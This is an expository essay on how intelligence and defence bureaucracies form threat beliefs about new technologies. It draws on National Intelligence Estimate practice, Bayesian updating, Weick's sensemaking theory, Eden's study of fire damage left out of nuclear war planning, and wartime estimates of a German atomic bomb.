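# How National Security Bureaucracies Form Beliefs About the Threat of a New Technology

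## What an ambiguous technology asks of an intelligence service

National security bureaucracies are the parts of a government that watch for foreign dangers and prepare to meet them. Collectors run spies, intercept communications and photograph other countries from space. Analysts turn the results into written judgments. Armed services and defence ministries plan forces and buy weapons based on those judgments, and political leaders decide what to do. Sometimes a new technology forces these people to judge a danger before the evidence is clear. It happened with the atomic bomb in the 1940s and the long-range missile in the 1950s, and it is happening again with artificial intelligence. The *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), a public report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American agencies, gives artificial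 intelligence its own heading.

A threat belief is an organization's working judgment of what a technology can do, who has or will have it, and how much harm could follow. The belief may be unwritten. An air force that starts buying interceptors holds a threat belief about bombers, whatever its analysts have written. A technology is ambiguous when well-informed people can reasonably interpret the available evidence about its capability, uses and pace of development in several ways. Ambiguity is a different problem from secrecy, because even a spy who steals a device's blueprints can't learn how well it will work if its builders don't know.

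The American intelligence bureaucracy is large and unusually well documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, updated in September 2026, lists 18 intelligence organizations, nine of them inside the Department of Defense. The National Reconnaissance Office builds and operates satellites, the National Security Agency intercepts signals, the CIA collects by clandestine means and the Defense Intelligence Agency follows foreign armed forces. The Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force each have an intelligence arm. The work of these arms includes long-range threat analysis that can inform the development of new weapons, so the office that assesses a foreign bomber may belong to the service that wants money for its own bombers.

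According to the National Academies' *The Work of the Intelligence Analyst* (2019), analysts keep a running list of questions, tell collectors which gaps matter most, and work from a set of hypotheses about their subject that largely determines what they ask. An analyst who assumes that a country's weapons programme is dormant will request different reports from one who assumes that it is hidden. Organizational researchers call such a set of assumptions a frame.

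### One estimate, from question to use

An estimate is a formal written intelligence judgment about something not directly known, often a forecast. The most authoritative American kind is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the agreed judgment of the intelligence agencies on one question, with any dissents recorded. An NIE covers only foreign developments. A separate kind of study, the net assessment, compares those developments with American forces, as the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* explains.

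The Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates* traces the history of the most notorious NIE, the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. In mid-September 2002 President George W. Bush asked Congress for authority to use force against Iraq. No NIE on the state of Iraq's weapons programmes existed, and Senator Dianne Feinstein asked the Director of Central Intelligence for one on "an immediate basis".

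Work on an estimate normally begins with terms of reference, a short paper that sets out the questions. Sherman Kent (1975) recalled that at the CIA's Board of National Estimates, which produced the early NIEs, drafters included the important questions whether or not anyone could supply facts to answer them. Collectors then used the paper to guide their search. In the Iraqi case there was little to find, and after United Nations inspectors left the country in 1998, American intelligence had no human sources there reporting on the weapons.

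Agencies next send in contributions, and a lead drafter combines them. Kent allowed six to eight weeks for an ordinary estimate, and the big papers on Soviet forces often took six to eight months. The Iraq drafters finished in under three weeks, borrowing partly from existing papers. The Senate's intelligence committee concluded in July 2004 that the drafters had relied more on an assumption that Iraq had the weapons than on an objective evaluation of their information.

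Representatives of the agencies then go through the draft together. Much of the argument is about words, which can mean different things even to the people who agreed on them. In 1951 Kent's board wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When he polled the members, one had meant odds of about 80 to 20 in favour of an attack, another had meant 20 to 80, and the rest fell somewhere in between. Under ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), American analysts now choose from fixed terms with percentages attached, such as "likely" for 55 to 80 percent and "very unlikely" for 5 to 20 percent. They must also distinguish the likelihood of an event from their confidence in the basis for the judgment, which depends on the quality of the sources and the reasoning. An analyst can judge a weapon 30 percent likely but have low confidence in that estimate.

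An agency that cannot accept the draft may record its disagreement in a dissent footnote, printed in the shared estimate. In Kent's day, agencies did not settle such disputes by vote, because the text belonged to the Director of Central Intelligence. When several agencies argued together that the majority should decide the wording, the board refused. Kent thought the footnote indispensable, because negotiating away every difference would have produced platitudes and forcing the text on unwilling agencies would have produced a revolt. But he was critical of some footnotes, recalling that in years when the Air Force wanted money for a nuclear-powered aircraft, it would dissent from any comment that the Soviets were cool toward such a project. He allowed that it was perhaps unfair to infer that the Air Force dissented to help its case for funding.

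Budgets explain the 2002 dissents over Iraq's weapons much less well. The State Department's intelligence bureau found too little evidence to conclude that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, and doubted that a shipment of aluminium tubes was meant for uranium-enrichment centrifuges. The Air Force's intelligence director thought it unlikely that Iraq was developing its drones to deliver biological agents. A commission that later examined the intelligence failure worried that vague language in an estimate can hide cases where the dissenting agency knows more than the majority.

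Once the heads of the agencies approve an NIE, it goes to the president, senior policymakers, the relevant members of Congress and whoever requested it. Bush and other officials cited the majority's judgments in their case for war. The Senate committee found that most of the major judgments either overstated the underlying reporting or were not supported by it.

Officials have since tightened the procedure, adding a compulsory review of sources and a fuller explanation of differences among agencies. In late 2026, the process is less orderly in practice than it was designed to be. Griffin's *Estimating the estimators* reports that the National Intelligence Council, which now runs the NIE process, has moved into ODNI's headquarters and lost several senior staff. Two US officials told Reuters that the CIA had stopped co-authoring assessments with the council, according to The Jerusalem Post's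 *US officials say intelligence sharing fractured during Trump's second term*. A CIA spokesperson replied that the agency "participates fully". Other current and former officials told Reuters that some analysts now avoid writing judgments that conflict with the White House's views.

### Capability, possession and intention

People arguing about a dangerous technology tend to confuse what it can do, who has it, and what the holder means to do with it. Each question requires different evidence. Physics and testing show what a device can do. Satellites, intercepts and spies may show who has one. The holder's intentions depend on a few people, who may not have decided yet.

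Gregory Treverton, a former chairman of the National Intelligence Council, and his co-author Agrell distinguish puzzles from mysteries, a scheme that the National Academies adopt. A puzzle has an answer, though the analyst may not know it. The answer to a mystery depends on things that are not yet settled, so analysts can only forecast it. Whether a state has a weapon is usually a puzzle, while what it intends to do with the weapon is often a mystery. What the weapon can do is a puzzle that testing can solve if the weapon is mature, but if it is new, its capability can be a mystery even to its inventors.

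In 1962 American analysts knew that the Soviet Union had missiles that could strike the United States from Cuba, and knew roughly their capabilities. But they misjudged Soviet intentions, concluding that Moscow would not put the missiles there. According to the CIA's *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates*, the United States discovered them only because the agency's director, John McCone, ignored his analysts' advice and pressed for reconnaissance flights.

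The November 2007 NIE on Iran distinguished capability from intention, but its readers did not. It judged that Iran was still enriching uranium for declared civilian use, that it had halted its nuclear weapons programme in fall 2003, and that it was keeping open the option of restarting. The first judgment concerns capability, and the other two concern intention. The halt drew most of the attention, though a country that continues to enrich uranium also continues to learn how. Confusing capability with intention can also exaggerate a threat. In 2002, the evidence showed that Iraq was trying to buy aluminium tubes. Concluding that it had revived its bomb programme required one inference about what the tubes were good for and another about what Baghdad wanted, and the State Department's intelligence bureau doubted both.

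### Two kinds of error and their costs

When the evidence is fixed, an intelligence service that underestimates threats less often will overestimate them more often, and vice versa. An analyst who sounds the alarm at every hint will miss few attacks but warn of many that never come. *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance* (McClelland, 2011) applies signal detection theory, which is built around this trade-off, to intelligence. The theory distinguishes between analysts' ability to tell real threats from harmless ones and the decision rule that sets how readily they raise an alarm. The National Academies volume that contains the chapter uses this distinction to separate two explanations for the failure over Iraq's weapons, a systematic lean toward false alarms and a failure to understand the evidence. Better sources help with poor understanding but do little to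 correct a rule that treats every doubt as a reason for alarm.

Intelligence agencies have long made both errors. According to War on the Rocks, American and Israeli agencies had intelligence before the Yom Kippur War of 1973 showing military activity consistent with an attack, but still judged that the Arab armies would not attack. Agencies overestimated the threat in the case of Iraq in 2002 and in the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, which rested on what the CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* calls "reasonable, although erroneous estimates" of future Soviet missile strength.

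The two errors rarely do equal harm, so a cautious planner may prepare for a weapon they do not expect. Suppose that preparing needlessly causes a loss of 5 units and facing the weapon unprepared causes a loss of 100. Preparing is then the better choice whenever the probability of the weapon exceeds 5/(5 + 100), a little under 5 percent. A defence ministry that sees only a 10 percent chance of the weapon ever appearing should still prepare.

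The ministry's choice to plan against a worst case is rational. It is not yet threat inflation, which means describing a danger as greater than the available evidence supports, because the ministry has claimed nothing about how likely that case is. The problem starts when people stop identifying the worst case as a planning assumption. A budget request then describes a weapon that planners prepared for at a 10 percent probability as one the enemy will have, and the next group of analysts reads the request as a finding.

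The argument also assumes that false alarms do little harm. This is true when the response is research or shelters. But when the response is an invasion, or a build-up that frightens a rival into one of its own, overestimating the threat can do as much harm as underestimating it. If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold in the example rises from 5 percent to 50 percent. Whether it is better to be safe than sorry therefore depends on the action being considered.

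### How far a new report should move a belief

Updating means changing a belief by as much as new evidence warrants. The yardstick for "as much as" is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds on one hypothesis against another before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under the first hypothesis than under the second. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, Zlotnick describes trials of the theorem in which he took part as a CIA analyst. In his example, if foreign troops are twice as likely to move to a border when war is imminent as when it is not, news of such a move has a likelihood ratio of 2 and doubles the odds on war. A report that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should leave the odds unchanged,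 however alarming it sounds.

Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* gives a case from a CIA project of the mid-1970s. An analyst puts the chance of a major Israeli offensive against Syria within 30 days at 10 percent. Israel's finance minister then describes the economy as one of war and scarcity. The analyst thinks such a remark is 99 percent likely if Israel is planning an attack and 80 percent likely if it is not.

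Prior odds 1 to 9; likelihood ratio 0.99 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 1.24.
Posterior odds ≈ 1.24 to 9, a probability of about 12 percent.

A warlike remark from a cabinet minister should raise an intelligence service's estimate of the probability of a threat by two percentage points. A service that barely changes its estimate after a dramatic report may be stubborn, or it may have calculated that the report is weak evidence.

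Schweitzer found that the calculations moved toward "no hostilities" sooner than the analysts' intuition did. But none of the hostilities his teams were watching for broke out during the trials, so nobody learned whether the method would have caught a real attack. He also found that a few analysts skewed their numbers slightly when they disliked where the result was heading. Taking their names off the Bayesian charts and giving them a separate chart for their hunches solved the problem.

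The deeper difficulty is choosing the hypotheses, because Bayes' rule compares only those that analysts have listed. Schweitzer's Middle East team settled on four and treated them as exclusive and complete, while knowing that they might overlap and did not cover everything. He recalled the Prussian general Moltke the Elder's remark that the enemy always seems to have three courses open and usually takes the fourth. Schweitzer also warned that the results become suspect when categories overlap, giving the example of a country that develops a purely peaceful nuclear capability. Such a country fits neither "building a bomb" nor "not building a bomb", and ambiguous technologies produce many similar cases.

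Zlotnick shows that the weight of a report depends on which hypotheses an analyst lists. In one example, a large power threatens a small neighbour and moves troops toward the border. An analyst who compares invasion only with "no invasion" sees the troop movement as strong evidence of war. A more experienced analyst splits "no invasion" into two hypotheses: the large power is applying heavy pressure short of war, or it is doing nothing much. Weeks of threats have already ruled out the second. Troops at the border are about as likely under heavy pressure as under a planned invasion, so the likelihood ratio is roughly 1 and the report barely changes the odds of war. Both analysts have applied Bayes' rule correctly, but to different lists of hypotheses. In hindsight, the same report looks like an obvious warning.

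Analysts can interpret evidence about a new technology in more ways than evidence about a border crisis. One office might consider only whether a rival has the weapon. Another might add the possibility of a programme that will fail, and a third might add a civilian programme that engineers could convert in a year. A purchase of specialized equipment would be strong evidence of a weapon to the first office and weak evidence to the third. The age of the evidence also matters, and Zlotnick notes that a report that bore on a government's policy in January bears less on its policy in February. Analysts also judge the credibility of evidence partly by what they already believe. Those who thought the Soviet Union would never be so foolish as to send missiles to Cuba had a reason to discount the refugees who said they had seen some.

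Leaving a hypothesis out does more damage than giving it a low probability. Schweitzer told his analysts never to assign a probability of zero, because later evidence is multiplied into the estimate and cannot raise it from zero. A hypothesis that nobody has listed is in effect at zero from the start. ODNI's standards address this problem by requiring analysts to assess plausible alternative hypotheses and name the indicators that would change their judgment, but the people who hold the existing belief still decide which alternatives are plausible.

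## How organizations turn unclear signals into a settled view

Before an analyst can apply Bayes' rule to a report, somebody has to decide that an event deserves a report and choose words to describe it. Much of a threat belief forms in those early choices, among people who may not think of themselves as judging anything. Organizational researchers use the term sensemaking for the process by which people in an organization turn unclear events into a shared account they can act on. The idea comes mainly from Karl Weick, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, and has since spread into government. The National Academies describe sensemaking as the intelligence analyst's primary function.

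### From a noticed event to a stored answer

Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld (2005), in *Organizing and the Process of Sensemaking*, describe a cycle in which people notice something odd and single it out. They label it, which makes it resemble things they already know how to handle. They then choose a plausible story to explain it and act on that story. If the story holds up tolerably well, they keep it, and it shapes what they notice next.

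Suppose an intercepted invoice shows that a foreign research institute has bought forty high-speed cameras. Most people who read the intercept would pass over it. One analyst notices it because she used to work on explosives and knows that engineers film detonations with such cameras. She files the purchase under "weapons testing", a label that omits the cameras' other uses, such as filming car crashes and breaking glass. A colleague recalls that the institute's director once worked at an arsenal, and the office now explains the purchase as part of warhead testing. It asks for satellite coverage of the site. A year later, a new analyst inherits a folder marked "warhead work" and starts from there. Nobody has reasoned badly, but the doubt that everyone would have admitted on the first day is gone.

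Weick's *Sensemaking in Organizations* (1995) lists seven properties of sensemaking. It starts from people's sense of who they are, looks backward, partly creates the surroundings that people then interpret, is social, never stops, relies on a few extracted cues, and is driven more by plausibility than accuracy. The last property matters most for intelligence work, because a duty officer needs an account that is good enough to act on by the afternoon, and an accurate one may require information that nobody can get. ODNI's standards tell analysts to assess alternative hypotheses, which is meant to reopen a choice that people under pressure tend to settle early.

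### Action that produces its own evidence

*Enacted Sensemaking in Crisis Situations* (Weick, 1988) calls the acting part of the cycle enactment and divides it into two steps. People first single out a portion of their experience for attention because of what they already believe. Then they act on that portion, guided by the same beliefs, and often push it toward what they expected. Weick concludes that "action tends to confirm preconceptions". His typical case is a plant operator facing a strange gauge reading, who has to act to find out what is wrong and changes the plant by doing so.

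Intelligence services can misread a rival's behavior when it is a response to their own government's actions. Suppose analysts see a 20 percent chance that a rival's laboratory is building a weapon. Their government publicly accuses the rival, and a month later the rival fences off the site and stops its scientists from travelling. Analysts who forget the accusation might put the probability of such secrecy at 90 percent for a weapons laboratory and 10 percent for a harmless one. But a harmless laboratory also has reason to restrict access after a foreign government accuses it, so its figure might be closer to 80 percent.

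Forgetting the accusation gives a likelihood ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.10 = 9, which turns prior odds of 1 to 4 into posterior odds of 9 to 4, or about 69 percent. Counting the accusation lowers the ratio to 0.90 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 1.13, which gives posterior odds of 1.13 to 4, or about 22 percent.

The rival has done the same thing in both calculations. The mistake is easy to make in the American system because National Intelligence Estimates cover only foreign developments, so their drafters have no obvious place to record what the United States did first.

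Public commitment makes this worse. Weick argues that when people take an action that is public, irrevocable and freely chosen, they build unusually strong justifications for it, which later become assumptions that nobody examines. His example is the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. Managers had chosen to keep the production of the poisonous gas secret, and justified this partly as a way to avoid unnecessary alarm. When the gas began to escape, staff switched off the warning siren after five minutes and did not restart it until 90 minutes into the leak. Weick advises finding out who is on record with irreversible assertions about a technology, since those assertions will have had the least scrutiny. In a security bureaucracy, these people and organizations would include any minister who has announced a threat and any agency whose name is on a published estimate.

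Weick also cites the political scientist Robert Jervis's observation that people more readily perceive a threat when they believe they can do something about it. Officers who command interceptors may therefore notice bombers sooner than they notice a danger their service has no programme to counter.

Weick thought that sensemaking seldom becomes a closed loop, because preconceptions are usually weak, actions novel and memories flawed. Security agencies look like an exception, because they teach doctrine, repeat the same surveillance year after year, and keep files.

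### Four ways of reading the world

Organizations differ in how hard they look for information and in whether they assume there is a fixed answer to find. Daft and Weick (1984), in *Toward a Model of Organizations as Interpretation Systems*, illustrate the second difference with the game of twenty questions. Ordinarily, the guesser has to find a word the other players have chosen. The physicist John Wheeler described a variant in which the players secretly choose no word. Each may answer yes or no as he pleases, provided he can think of a word that fits every answer so far. The guesser eventually arrives at "clouds", but different questions would have led him to another word.

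Daft and Weick sort organizations into four modes, based on two questions. The first is whether managers assume that the environment is analyzable, so that a correct answer exists for them to find. The second is whether the organization probes its surroundings or accepts whatever information comes in. Daft and Weick had businesses in mind, and the last column of the table applies their scheme to intelligence.

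| Mode | Environment | Search | An intelligence office in this mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovering | Analyzable | Active: special studies, measurement, formal data | Counts missile silos in satellite photographs |
| Conditioned viewing | Analyzable | Passive: routine reports, established sources | Updates last year's tables of foreign forces |
| Enacting | Not analyzable | Active: experiment, learning by doing | Has engineers build the suspected device to see whether it works |
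| Undirected viewing | Not analyzable | Passive: hunches, rumours, chance contacts | Relies on what a scientist happened to hear at a conference |

Most of a large intelligence service works in the discovering mode. It lists gaps and tasks collectors on the assumption that an answer exists and somebody is hiding it. Daft and Weick, citing the sociologist Harold Wilensky, note that organizations spend more on searching when they see their surroundings as hostile, as spy agencies almost always do. The discovering mode works well for puzzles like the number of Soviet missiles. In his foreword to Moore's *Sensemaking* (2011), Treverton quotes young analysts at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets satellite imagery. They said that analysts there used to know what they were looking for, since one Soviet T-72 tank meant others nearby, but now looked for activities without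 knowing which ones.

In Wheeler's version of twenty questions, nobody chooses a word beforehand, and the players' questions help determine which word emerges. Assessing an ambiguous technology is similar. If the inventors don't yet know what a device will do, the questions analysts ask will partly settle the answer they get. An office used to looking for facts that already exist will probably still count laboratories, engineers or tonnes of some special material, and present the total as a measure of capability.

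Daft and Weick expected young organizations to experiment and older ones to drift toward accepting their environment as given. Analysts on a long-established threat desk may therefore believe they are still making discoveries when they are only updating their tables. The model fits intelligence services less well where it assumes that a small group of senior managers forms an organization's interpretation. In an intelligence service, working-level analysts do much of the interpreting, and two offices in the same building can be in different modes.

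### Frames, and who holds them

The psychologist Gary Klein, who studied how firefighters and other experts decide under pressure, developed a data/frame account with several colleagues in the 2000s. A few striking cues bring a frame to mind, and the person then looks for whatever else that frame implies, so the frame also determines what counts as data. When something doesn't fit, people can extend the frame, explain the misfit away, or question the frame and compare it with another. Klein and his colleagues thought that experts and novices reason in much the same way, but that experts have richer frames to draw on.

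On this view, analysts are often right to explain away a report that doesn't fit their interpretation. Most such reports are noise, and an analyst who abandoned her interpretation at each one could never settle on any. But because each dismissal is reasonable on its own, analysts may not notice how many reports they have dismissed.

Wanda Orlikowski and Debra Gash, in *Technological Frames* (1994), showed that groups inside one organization can understand the same technology differently. At a large consulting firm introducing Notes, a program for sharing documents and discussions, the technologists expected it to change how consultants worked together. Many consultants saw it as another personal tool, like a spreadsheet, and had little reason to share their expertise because the firm rewarded individuals for having it. Orlikowski and Gash called these differing views incongruent frames and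 blamed them for much of the difficulty that followed. Weapons designers, intelligence analysts and budget officers can disagree in this way about a new device for years without noticing, because they all call it by the same name.

### Blast without fire

The fullest study of a frame inside a national security bureaucracy is Eden's *Whole World on Fire* (2004). Eden examines why nuclear war planners calculated blast damage for half a century but left out fire damage, even though American officials knew nuclear weapons better than anyone.

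A nuclear explosion crushes buildings with a wave of high pressure and ignites paper, wood and furnishings over a wide area with a flash of heat. The separate fires can merge into a mass fire, or firestorm, with hurricane-force winds. In *City on Fire*, Eden (2004) imagines a 300-kiloton weapon, 20 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, exploding 1,500 feet above the Pentagon. Burr (2004), in *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms*, a collection of declassified documents on the case, quotes her conclusion that a mass fire would engulf 40 to 65 square miles within tens of minutes. A 1990 study for the Defense Nuclear Agency put the radius of fire damage at two to five times that of blast, which means fire would damage at least four times the area.

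Eden traces the omission of fire damage to an organizational frame, a term she adapted from the sociologist Wiebe Bijker's work on technological frames (*Response to My Critics*, 2006). A frame covers how an organization represents a problem and what it requires of a solution, and it grows out of the organization's history and goals. The Air Force's goal was precision bombing, which meant hitting a particular factory and knocking it down. Harold Brode, a physicist who studied the effects of nuclear weapons for decades, recalled in a letter to Physics Today (2005) that civil engineers with experience in structural dynamics shaped the early targeting methods, and that no comparable experts in fire took part. Some of the surveyors at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, who had been told to measure blast, complained that fire damage was getting in their way.

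By the early 1950s, analysts in Air Force intelligence routinely used the Vulnerability Number system to rate targets and predict blast damage with considerable accuracy. The system did not cover fire. The analysts knew that nuclear explosions could cause mass fires but thought these depended on too many unknowns to predict. On 17 March 1953, test staff in Nevada exploded a nuclear device near a wooden house, which they had made highly fire-resistant so that they could measure the blast. The photographs of the house's destruction became famous.

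This case shows both of Weick's steps of enactment. Officials believed they could measure blast but not fire, so they designed tests that produced good numbers for blast and none for fire. By 1961 officials were using this lopsided record as an argument about fire. The joint staff that drew up the nuclear war plan reviewed the question and concluded that firestorms "may or may not occur".

Outsiders and a few insiders had already noticed the gap. Analysts at RAND, then the Air Force's own research arm, wrote in 1952 that a five-megaton bomb on a city would cause a firestorm as far as four miles out. In late 1960, Defense Secretary Thomas Gates, Navy chief Admiral Arleigh Burke, and President Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, objected to the first integrated war plan. Kistiakowsky told the president that the planners had measured damage by blast alone, and Eisenhower said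 the briefing had "frightened the devil out of me". But he was about to leave office, and the plan stayed in place.

Brode and Richard Small argued in 1983 that planners could predict fire about as reliably as blast, and Brode's group then developed a method for including it. The method came close to adoption, but in the early 1990s Vice Admiral Michael Colley, deputy director of the planning staff, cancelled the research. He told Eden that "fire is gravy", meaning that it made the damage worse but he saw no need to measure it.

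Zimmerman (2005), reviewing *Whole World on Fire*, thought the neglect of fire damage needed little explanation. He pointed out that no reliable computation of mass fires existed before the 1980s and that government offices are slow to change. He also read the book as a conspiracy theory, which Eden denied, and he apologized for misstating the size and height of her hypothetical explosions. His point about computation is a good one for the 1950s, but planners lacked the computations partly because they had put their effort elsewhere. Brode thought the early targeting plans might have looked different had they studied fire as hard as blast. Other parts of the government did fund fire research. The Nautilus Institute's *Lynn Eden/Hal Brode Nuclear Correspondence* lists a 1967 meeting of civil defence contractors whose papers included models of fire spread and a "Fire Storm Exploratory Analysis".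 Civil defence officials had to consider fire from the start because they had to think about people in shelters.

Whether it was prudent to leave out fire, which nobody could predict well, depends on what the calculation is for. A planner who must be certain of destroying a target can ignore fire and treat any damage it does as a safety margin. But as Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich point out, planners also estimate damage in order to limit harm to civilians, and leaving out fire makes them dangerously underestimate that harm.

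### Rival explanations

Each of the main alternatives to sensemaking predicts something different about when an official belief should change.

If officials learn rationally, they update their beliefs as Bayes' rule requires. Agencies that see the same evidence should converge, and strong new evidence should shift a belief no matter who presents it. Some behaviour fits this model. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (2018), a study of more than 18,000 documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958 to 1963, found that Soviet actions moved the White House's assessments of Soviet resolve more than Soviet statements did. This is consistent with rational learning, since rational observers should discount statements that commit the speaker to little. But the study also found that private statements moved those assessments more than public ones, although many theorists think private statements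 commit the speaker to less. The fire case fits rational learning poorly, because the planning staff were offered a better method and stopped the research.

Graham Allison and Morton Halperin, whose work around 1970 shaped the study of bureaucratic politics, explained officials' views mainly by their interests. Officials tend to see an issue as their office needs to see it, and Halperin added that a military service fights hardest for the missions it considers its essence, such as flying bombers. If so, an agency's estimates should follow its stake in the answer and change when that stake changes. This would explain why planners left out fire damage, because a planner who counts only blast needs more weapons per target. The magazine summary of Eden's own article suggests this reading with its statement that planners "were able to demand a far larger nuclear arsenal than necessary".

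Eden told Physics Today that she argues "vigorously" against organizational interest as the cause. She found no fear among officials that their calculations would reach the public. State Department officials, who had no Air Force budget to protect, also left out fire damage. When they briefed Secretary of State John Foster Dulles in 1957 on what a nuclear strike would do to the Soviet Union, they measured the destruction by blast.

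Two of the documents in Burr's collection are harder to explain with Lynn Eden's idea of organizational frames. Burke did raise the matter of fire, but he saw the joint planning staff as an Air Force grab for power, so his objection also served the Navy's interests. And in 1957 Captain John Morse, an adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, described a Pentagon study which found that planners could get the destruction they wanted from smaller weapons if they counted every effect. According to Morse, the Pentagon "rigorously suppressed" the study and destroyed all copies. A frame may explain why most planners never thought about fire, but it can't explain why officials would destroy a study whose findings they had noticed.

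Joshua Rovner's *Fixing the Facts* (2011) attributes the distortion to political leaders, who press intelligence agencies for support when they have publicly committed themselves to a policy that faces serious opposition at home. On this account, estimates should stay fairly independent while a leader is undecided and shift toward the policy after the leader commits to it. The 2002 Iraq estimate is a likely example. The account does not explain why fire was left out of nuclear damage calculations, since the leaders who took an interest, Gates and Eisenhower, wanted less overkill, and Eden judges that high-level political direction never closely guided the calculations.

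Jervis argues in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that people fit new information to what they already believe, often without any motive to do so. If this individual bias were the whole explanation, colleagues with different beliefs would make different errors, and an organization should lose an error when it replaces the person who made it. But the exclusive attention to blast lasted some forty years, far longer than any officer's posting, so the organization must have been passing it on.

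### Two studies of the archives

In *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Yarhi-Milo (2013) tested how leaders and intelligence communities judge an adversary's political intentions. She drew on 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports for three cases: the Carter administration's view of the Soviet Union as détente collapsed, the Reagan administration's view as the Cold War ended, and British assessments of Nazi Germany before the Second World War. She compared several theses about which evidence observers use, such as the adversary's military capabilities or its behaviour, especially actions that require some sacrifice. Her own "selective attention" thesis is that leaders rely on information that is vivid to them, while intelligence organizations rely on the military indicators they have long experience of counting.

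The cases strongly supported the selective attention thesis and gave mixed support to the capabilities and behaviour theses. In an interview with Princeton Alumni Weekly, Yarhi-Milo said that leaders lean heavily on face-to-face meetings and often ignore their own experts' evaluations. This result is hard to explain by rational learning, because leaders and analysts in the same government, watching the same adversary in the same years, attended to different things. It fits an explanation based on frames for the intelligence side and on individual psychology for the leaders. However, archives record the reasons people wrote down, which may differ from what persuaded them. All three cases also concern large states judging other large states' intentions, where analysts had plenty of hardware to count.

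Schub (2022) argues in *Informing the Leader* that presidents lack time in a crisis, so they delegate information gathering to advisers who head bureaucracies. Some advisers specialize in an adversary's political attributes, such as its resolve, and others in its military attributes, which are easier to assess. Schub used automated text analysis to score the advice that officials gave American presidents during the Cold War for political or military content, uncertainty and hawkishness. State Department officials were substantially more likely than officials from other bureaucracies to discuss an adversary's political attributes. An adviser's role also affected how uncertain the advice was, as one would expect if some advisers specialize in attributes that are harder to assess.

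This can distort a president's picture even when every adviser is unselfish, honest and competent. A president who listens mostly to the military will hear more about what the adversary has than about what it wants, and will hear it in more confident terms. Schub's evidence comes from crises, when time is short, and it shows what advisers emphasized, not whether they were right. Advisers within the same organization also differ. *The Role of Advisors* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2025) argues that advisers' ideological dispositions and social environments shape how they read events, alongside the offices they represent.

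### Where sensemaking is too loose

Sensemaking is most useful for explaining errors that nobody ordered or gained from. Interests and political pressure can explain why officials give a slanted answer to a question, but they are less useful for explaining why no one asked it. Air Force analysts in the 1950s, for example, worked within a system in which the question of fire did not come up.

The weakness of sensemaking theory is that researchers can apply it to almost any outcome after the event. They can say an agency's frame held if it keeps its belief, or that its staff reframed if it changes its mind. Unless somebody can identify the frame before seeing the outcome, no finding could count against the theory. Daft and Weick partly acknowledged this, offering their model as tentative hypotheses and accepting that a model both general and simple would not be accurate about details. Thirty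 years later, *Making sense of the sensemaking perspective* (2014) observed that only a handful of researchers had engaged critically with Weick's approach. Schildt, a management scholar, adds that theories of sensemaking tend to leave out power. They do little to explain which frame prevails when two offices hold incongruent ones. In the fire case, an admiral with authority over the research money settled the matter.

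Eden's version is easier to test than most because she ties the frame to an organization's doctrine, the kinds of expert it hired, and what its experiments measured, all of which an outsider could check in advance. The outsider could then predict which effects of a weapon the organization would come to understand and which it would call unpredictable. Britain would be a good test case. The Royal Air Force set out to burn German cities in the Second World War, so if its successors also left fire out of their nuclear calculations, the American doctrine of precision bombing can't be the main cause. Eden asked historians about the British side but did not search the archives there. She also asked a few retired Russian generals about their own practice. At one point she thought she had a clear answer, but it became unclear when she asked for clarification.

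## Estimating by analogy: the German and Soviet atomic bombs

In the 1940s, analysts who had to estimate when another country would have an atomic bomb could measure almost nothing, because the weapon was new and other countries hid their programmes. The only programme they knew in detail was the American Manhattan Project, so they used it as their model. Intelligence officers call this mirror-imaging, which means assuming that another state would do what one's own state did or would do.

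Applied to a bomb programme, the method comes down to a sum:

rival's first bomb = rival's starting date + time one's own programme took + allowance for the rival's ability

The analyst can look up only the middle term. The starting date has to come from intelligence, and the analyst bases the allowance largely on the rival's reputation. American scientists thought German physicists were at least their equals, while many American officials thought Soviet science was backward. So the same method led Americans to expect a bomb that Germany never built, and to expect the Soviet bomb almost four years later than it came.

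### The German bomb

The scientists who feared a German bomb had good reasons. Otto Hahn, Lise Meitner and Fritz Strassmann had discovered in Germany in 1938 that uranium atoms can split and release energy. Werner Heisenberg, one of the greatest living physicists, had turned down American job offers in 1939 and gone home. Germany also held uranium mines in Czechoslovakia and Europe's only working heavy-water plant, in Norway. Heavy water is a moderator, which slows neutrons enough for a chain reaction to sustain itself in a reactor. Very pure graphite also works as a moderator.

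The opening chapters of Houghton's *The Principal Uncertainty* (2013) describe how American scientists used these facts to estimate dates for the German bomb program. In June 1942 the chemist Harold Urey assumed that the Germans had started a year before the Americans and were no less efficient. The Americans needed two more years to get a plant for separating uranium isotopes running, so he reasoned that the Germans should have one by the summer of 1943. The physicist Arthur Compton made a similar calculation, telling Vannevar Bush, the government's chief wartime scientist, that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943".

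The evidence for a German lead was thin. On 1 June 1942 the physicist Leo Szilard passed on a story that the Germans had a chain reaction going. He had heard it from a colleague, who had heard it from the son of a German physicist. By 15 July Compton, presumably relying on the same story, was writing of "apparently reliable information" that the reaction worked, and guessing that it had been running for two or three months. American scientists did not achieve a chain reaction until December. Some of those working in Chicago sent their families to the country because they were sure that Hitler would drop radioactive material on the city that Christmas.

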